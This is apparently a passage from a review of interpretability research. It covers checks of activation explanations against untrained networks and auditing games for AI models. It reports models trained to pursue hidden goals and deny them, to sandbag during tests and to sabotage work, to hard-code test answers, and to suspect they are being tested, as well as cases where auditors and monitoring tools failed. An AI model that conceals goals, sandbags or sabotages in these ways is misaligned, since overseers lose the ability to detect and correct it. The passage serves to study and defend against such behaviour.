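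Two other checks used the reconstructor. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The researchers also reworded descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not using a private code. Rewording would not expose the cat and dog example, however, because a paraphrase of "cat" still means a cat.

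Claims about a model's plans or suspicions are harder to check because the input text does not contain the answer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes part of this problem easier by filling in templates for a story and a marketplace, so the researchers know exactly what information each activation could hold.

The evidence on whether longer training helps is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly constant as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. The paper proposes Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for how well it fits the whole range of activations compatible with it, instead of for one best guess. On three families of open models,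 this method preserved the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

Activation oracles, a related tool, answer a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers train them on cases where the answer is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers, which are hard to detect when a leading question suggests them.

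An unprompted description can therefore be better evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

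## The same methods applied to untrained networks

Explanation methods can produce plausible but false results, as when a language model writes a fluent but false description of an activation. The random-weight control checks for this by running the method on an untrained network. Any explanation the method gives there must come from the input, the network's design or the method itself.

In a famous precedent from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time indicated that parts of the salmon's brain responded to the task. The scanner divides the brain into many small blocks, and the analysis tested each block separately. If 1,000 blocks contain only noise, and a block counts as a discovery when its result would arise by chance less than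 5% of the time, about 50 blocks will pass. The remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, which the analysis did not do.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check on neural networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's weights with random numbers and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. Such a map may just follow the outlines in the photograph, so it is poor evidence of what the network learned.

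### Sentiment in an untrained BERT

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the scan, Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They gave it random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the words of each sentence and found the main directions along which the sentences differed. Several of these directions correlated with whether the review was favourable, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

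Méloux and colleagues deliberately repeated the salmon study's error in their correlations, which they do not expect to survive a stricter threshold. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the untrained network does contain the information the probe uses. An untrained BERT gives each word fragment a random list of numbers, but always the same list for the same fragment. "Wonderful" and "awful" therefore start out different, and the random layers preserve much of the difference. A probe can learn which patterns go with favourable reviews, but this does not show that BERT has learned to detect sentiment.

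### A test against many random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with a whole set of random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to each random network, then computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

In an invented example, a probe on a trained network classifies 72% of 1,000 sentences correctly. This is far above chance, since guessing would give about 50%, give or take 1.6 points. But if 3 of 20 random networks also reach 72% or more, then p = 4/21 = 0.19, and the trained network's score is not clearly better than theirs. If none of the 20 had reached 72%, p would be 1/21, or 0.048. Using more random networks allows smaller values, down to 1/101 for a hundred.

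They ran the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each time. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. But the trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, so this result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Averaging over all the words in a sentence may also hide what training adds, such as the difference between "good" and "not good".

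For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks. Much of the information is available from the words themselves. For example, "the" is an article in any sentence.

The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained table that turns word fragments into numbers. That table alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing its output through random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the typical variation among the random networks. This is strong evidence that the trained layers add some geographic information, but most of the probe's success came from the table.

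Randomising the whole network tests whether training mattered, while randomising everything except the table tests what the later layers contribute. Neither control tests whether the network uses the property, which is one reason passing either one shows little.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active learned features, are harder to check than probes because nobody knows beforehand which features they should find. Researchers rely on general quality scores instead. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

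- the ordinary trained model
- copies with random weights, most of them drawn to match the average and spread of the trained weights
- the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each word fragment, so that no word had a consistent representation

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 learned features sampled from each autoencoder. Given texts with some word fragments marked, the same model then judged from each description whether the feature was active on the marked fragments. The score is the chance that the model rates a correct marking above an incorrect one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

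For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the version with inconsistent words scored near 0.5. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random versions about equally well. The scores can therefore be evidence that activations have some structure, but not that training produced it. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier finding that similar scores clearly separated the two in one-layer transformers. The scores therefore seem to become less informative as models grow.

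A different measure did distinguish the trained models. Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated a feature most strongly and measured how widely its activation was spread over different word fragments, using the entropy:

entropy = −sum of p × log₂ p

Here p is a fragment's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that is active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight fragments has an entropy of 3.

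| Version of the model | Description scores | Spread over word fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | high | grows in later layers |
| Random weights | similar | mostly low, with no such growth |
| Fresh random numbers for each word | near guessing | high throughout |

Most features in the random networks probably detected only one or a few particular word fragments. Such features are easy to describe, which explains the good scores. A wide spread means little by itself, because a feature of pure noise also has one (last row). In the trained models, features were easy to describe and, in later layers, also active on a wider range of words.

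Heap and colleagues also suggest why random networks give readable features. Suppose an input is made of a few ingredients from a long list, so that its activation is 3 × d₁ + 2 × d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are directions. Multiplying this by a random table of weights W gives 3 × Wd₁ + 2 × Wd₂. This changes the directions but keeps the amounts, so an autoencoder can still recover them. In experiments on artificial data, small random networks also seemed to add such structure to inputs that lacked it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. If this account is right, the autoencoder describes the random network correctly, and the mistake is to assume that training produced the features it finds.

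### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that whether swapping activations avoids this problem depends on how freely the researcher may choose what to swap. Swapping seems to avoid it because a random network has no sensible behaviour to redirect. The paper studied causal abstraction, a formal version of the swap experiments, in which a network implements an algorithm if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

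In one of their tasks, the input is four items, and the answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. One algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. On the input A, A, B, C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". If the result for the first pair is replaced with the result from an input that begins D, E, the algorithm now has "no match" for both pairs, and its answer becomes "yes". If some part of a network holds the result for the first pair, copying that part's activation from the second input should also change the network's answer to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

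To find the matching part, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list in which certain entries are supposed to hold the intermediate value. They copy those entries from one run to another, reverse the map and run the rest of the network. The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are. A linear map can pick out directions that involve many neurons, and a non-linear map is itself a small neural network.

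Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map can be as complicated as necessary, a perfect one exists for every algorithm that solves the same task as the network. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce identical activations in any layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer.
- The network has room to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
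- The network solves the task.

The second assumption explains much of the result. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input exactly. A complicated enough map can compute any intermediate value of any algorithm from that activation, because those values depend only on the input. After a swap, the inverse map can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

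Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not solve the task. On the four-item task, the most complicated maps reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained network. The researchers also used the name task from the GPT-2 circuit, with an algorithm whose one intermediate value is whether the first or the second person mentioned gives something away. With non-linear maps, untrained Pythia models of every size from 31 million to 410 million weights matched this algorithm perfectly. These models could not choose the right name, so the match must have come largely from the map.

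Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match in the 410-million-weight model only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. A simple map that works is therefore much better evidence than a complicated one. But using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who train probes had the same argument about how complicated a probe may be, and never settled it.

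The theorem is less damaging than it may sound, because it does not guarantee that researchers can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. On the four-item task, even the non-linear maps stayed at about 50% for one algorithm that only copied the first item before computing the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. The swaps of "spider" for "ant" in Claude also differ because they exchanged fixed directions instead of training a flexible map to produce the desired answer.

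### How many explanations fit a tiny network

A method can return an explanation for a random network, where there is nothing to explain. For a trained network, several explanations may fit what it learned, so none can be identified as the right one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

Their main example was a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They explained it in the two ways researchers usually explain larger networks.

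1. Starting from the circuit, they tried every possible set of neurons and connections and kept those that computed XOR correctly without the rest. There were 85. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. The average circuit had 535.8 labellings, or about 45,500 in total.
2. Starting from the algorithm, they wrote down two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that matched each step under swaps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

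As the researchers widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas that passed the swap test. One computes XOR as "at least one, and not both", and another as "not (both or neither)". Both can use the same two neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as true or false. Most people would call this one explanation in two notations. Other differences are more substantial, such as which of two neurons carries the value for "at least one".

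The test is also weak, because two inputs that are each 0 or 1 give only four cases. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. The problem also arose in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The researchers searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

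Their later paper on dead salmons gives a minimal example that shows both the cause and a solution. A model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, A alone and B alone. Méloux and colleagues then force one unit to 1 while the input is 0.

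| Circuit | Output in normal use | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | matches X | 1 | 1 |
| A only | matches X | 1 | 0 |
| B only | matches X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | matches X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the model in every column. Adding experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly. The useful interventions are obvious in this example, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the redundant pathways.

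### Whether one explanation has to be right

Many researchers write as if each behaviour had a single mechanism to discover. Wang and colleagues, for instance, wrote of "discovering the circuit" for the name task. Philosophers call this view realism. It holds that a network runs a definite algorithm and that a good explanation identifies it. On this view, a different algorithm that gives the same answers is a wrong explanation.

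Pragmatists judge explanations by what people can do with them, such as predicting or controlling a model. Two explanations can both be good if they serve different purposes or describe the network at different levels. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

People holding the two views have already disagreed about a method for finding meaningful directions in activations. Critics pointed out that its interventions can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so the explanation may misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model. According to Méloux and colleagues' 2025 paper, stating the goal of the explanation resolved the dispute.

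Méloux and colleagues side with the pragmatists in the dead salmon paper. They argue that a realist, who wants to find the true algorithm, needs evidence that singles it out, which is the identifiability problem again. Pragmatists only need to show that an explanation is useful, but they still need a control, because an untrained network might give the same result.

The views differ less in practice once an explanation has to work in new situations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and picks the masculine form. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron determines the masculine form. "Responds to doctors" and "responds to men" then fit the neuron equally well. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender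 from profession, which is the bias an auditor would look for. The two descriptions make different predictions for a male nurse or a female doctor, so a pragmatist has as much reason as a realist to find out which is right. The philosophical disagreement remains for explanations that agree on every test anyone could run, but it has little practical importance there.

### Proposals for reporting results

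Several groups have proposed standards to deal with these problems. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. Researchers should then report how much error remains in the best explanation, how much the result varies between runs, and how it compares with a suitable control. If several explanations fit equally well, the paper should present all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. These steps need not take much computation, because the network does not have to be retrained and 20 random controls are enough to reach the 5% threshold. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

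Lee and colleagues ask that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they think many current explanations fall short. One of their examples is a learned feature for refusing requests, which researchers found with a sparse autoencoder on chat data but which did not generalise to ordinary web text.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, focus on the research community rather than individual papers. Two conflicting explanations, which had both passed peer review and which Wu, Jaburi and colleagues reconciled, motivated their proposal. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed replications and criticisms at any time, and where guidelines develop from what proves useful. One early guideline is to run every method on random models and check that the results get worse. Biologists have had similar minimum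 standards for reporting gene-activity experiments since 2001.

Lan and colleagues warn against treating such guidelines as a definitive checklist, because passing them can create a false sense of rigour. The random-weight control illustrates this danger. The XOR network had learned its task, so comparing it with a randomly weighted network would not help to choose between its labelled circuits.

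## A blind test: finding a hidden goal in a trained model

Tens of thousands of labelled circuits fitted the tiny XOR network, and nobody could say which was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a known fault into a model and asking colleagues who don't know what it is to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which one team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a concealed goal, and four other teams investigated it.

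### Planting the goal

Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judges by scoring answers. The scores can be wrong, so a chatbot might learn to aim for high scores instead of giving good answers. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained a chatbot on artificial documents that presented these errors as fact, many of them about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and never to admit why.

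To check whether the model had learned a goal rather than 47 separate habits, the researchers tested it on the five errors they had left out and on new ones they introduced during testing. It tended to exploit errors it had never practised. The only link between chocolate in recipes and needless decimal places is that the documents list both, so the model was probably acting on what it had read about reward models.

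The check is useful because a model can fail it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The trained behaviour carried over to the left-out errors much less well with one of their two training procedures than with the other.

### Four teams and three correct answers

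The teams first explored the model freely. Anthropic then told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. All three found the goal, but the fourth team, which had no training data, did not.

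| Method | What it produced | Part in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the model | odd habits, such as chocolate in sushi, with vague excuses | showed that something was wrong |
| Asking it to rate its own character | 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy | weak hint |
| Writing the start of its reply for it | occasional remarks about not mentioning reward models | strong hint |
| Searching the training data | documents about the 52 errors | decisive |
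| Sparse autoencoder | learned features for reward-model errors | led the fastest team to the documents |

Finding the documents was the breakthrough, because a team could then get the full list of errors by reading them or by asking the model directly. Interviewing the model therefore worked much better once the auditors knew what to ask about.

On the fastest team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the learned features that became active. Each feature came with the training texts that activated it most strongly, and some of those texts were about reward-model errors.

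Anthropic's researchers found the documents equally well with a simpler tool, semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. They used the same sentence as the query. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the autoencoder may have been matching them by topic rather than extracting knowledge that the model was hiding, as it first seemed.

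The autoencoder did better than semantic search when the researchers started from a single odd answer. Searching the training data with the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But some of the learned features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. Semantic search cannot link a particular answer to its cause in this way. However, the researchers already knew the cause, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a win in the game.

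### Why this is different from a faithfulness score

The people who calculate a faithfulness score generally choose the behaviour, the prompts and the kind of ablation, and these choices can change the score a great deal, as they did for GPT-2's name circuit. In the auditing game, Anthropic fixed the right answer in advance without telling the teams, and the result depended on whether they found it, so a plausible description of the wrong thing did not count as success.

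The game also tests whether people can use a method under time pressure, for example to find the one relevant learned feature among thousands. It does not test whether they understand the network, because a team could win by reading the right document without learning how the model decides to add chocolate.

Four teams are also too few to compare methods. If training data made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

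The result may also depend on how the researchers planted the goal. A small set of documents explained everything that was wrong with this model, but a goal that arises by accident in ordinary training may have no such set. Outside auditors rarely have a developer's training data, so they usually can't use influence functions either.

### AI auditors on the same model

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can run them repeatedly with and without a tool. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Semantic search and interpretability tools were key to solving it. Anthropic had also used this game to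 develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that the 2025 agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the planted documents, but not with one trained on text that excluded those documents. When they ran new agents with an autoencoder trained only on generic text, it did not reliably help. That autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model errors in general.

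Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, did better. Agents that used them sometimes found the root cause without any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read activation descriptions that identified this as a known reward-model bias.

Two details weaken this result as evidence that the tool reads activations accurately. The network that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the model trained on the planted documents, so it may have been drawing on its own memory of them. The researchers had also extended an earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the scheme undervalued. An auditor with access to the weights could still use the tool in the same way. But when the agents could search the part of the training data that contained the planted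 documents, they found the documents almost at once, and the descriptions added nothing.

In the Llama replication, questioning the model failed almost completely after it had learned to conceal its goal. One feature of an autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model was active both when the model exploited an error and on the planted documents. But in ordinary text, it was active on chemistry and other technical topics. The researchers did not run a blind game, so they could not tell whether an auditor would have noticed the feature.

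### Do internal tools beat questioning?

A single planted goal cannot settle the question, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator tried to identify each behaviour 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and another model judged whether any was right.

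| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Investigator writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three tools that helped most all prompt the model, using many varied prompts written by a second AI system. Without that second system, the same tools did no better than ordinary conversation. Tools that examine the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the hardest ones.

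Internal tools did help with some behaviours. One model was subtly hostile to AI regulation, and the investigator identified this by conversation alone in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because it could use learned features about AI governance to decide what to ask. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with two of the prompting tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed learned features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools created false leads. For example, models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have.

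*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested internal tools on clinical models with planted biases and also found uneven results. All three tools helped to uncover racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find.

These comparisons don't show whether a tool revealed something hidden or just prompted the model to disclose it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by controlling how truthfully models explained their decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model's hidden rule used between one and four of the facts. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

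When the researchers had trained a model to explain its rule correctly, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients identify the facts that affect the decision, while the other methods mostly reflect which facts appear in the prompt.

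Questioning the model has therefore worked better than using internal tools in most of these tests. The exceptions matter because auditors most need internal tools when a model's own account is missing or false, but the tools have helped only slightly in those cases.

### False alarms

Every AuditBench model had something wrong with it, and the investigator was not penalised for wrong guesses, but in a real audit the model may be fine. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this case with a control, in which an AI auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the model had been asked directly about hidden goals, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of trials that it had none. With two other prompts, the auditor was right about half the time. When it was wrong, it usually reported a goal of maximising user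 engagement, which is vague enough to fit almost any chatbot.

Human auditors have made the same kind of mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which investigators had to say which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

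The investigators had used probes for deception, along with transcripts and prompting. The probes flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the investigators did not know how far to trust them. In a second phase, they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but it also improved some harmless models. The final score was two out of five. Several other internal methods looked promising after the game, when everyone knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that the investigators could have won.

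### Planted faults and natural ones

A tool that finds planted behaviours may fail on natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tested four methods that examine a model's internals, and how easily these detected a quirk still depended strongly on how it had been trained. The methods often did worse when the researchers built the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise.

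In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected strange behaviour from ordinary use instead of planting it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, saying that it produced numbers from 2 to 9 when the range was 2 to 11. The misleading names of the code's two parameters, "max" and "min", caused the error. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

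The researchers gathered thousands of such cases and tested whether tools for examining a model's internals helped another AI system predict which edits to a prompt would change the behaviour. The predicting system did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than it did by reading the conversation alone. This held for AI systems from three companies. Three of the four authors had worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

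Their explanation is that narrow training leaves something in the activations that doesn't belong there, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can look for it. In natural cases, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools often described both that part and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The tools could only read activations, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment, so these results are not evidence against activation patching or ablation.

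### Internal methods in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues note that in its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses internal tools to study questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic mostly hedges these findings.

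Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how researchers can gather evidence when they don't already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens (word fragments) from each of the model's responses and checked whether the description of any token mentioned being tested. Descriptions mentioned it in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Descriptions also mentioned being tested in two of 50 real coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations.

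The researchers then rewrote prompts to look more realistic, which lowered the figure or left it unchanged. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, and the figure moved in the expected direction. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but they do not show how strongly the model suspected a test in any one case. In an evaluation involving blackmail, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model's own text did.

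The same audit produced the explanation for the Russian replies. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined this and three other published successes of the tool, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved time, but these cases do not show that it found anything a good guess would have missed.

Anthropic has also run a blind test of its audit process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An automated agent tested all five through conversations and simulated tasks, producing about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A human auditor then used the agent's reports to classify all five correctly within two hours.

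The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it by averaging over thousands of them. The auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The models had not learned to hide their sabotage, so the test shows that the process can catch a model that sabotages openly, which is easier than finding a concealed goal.
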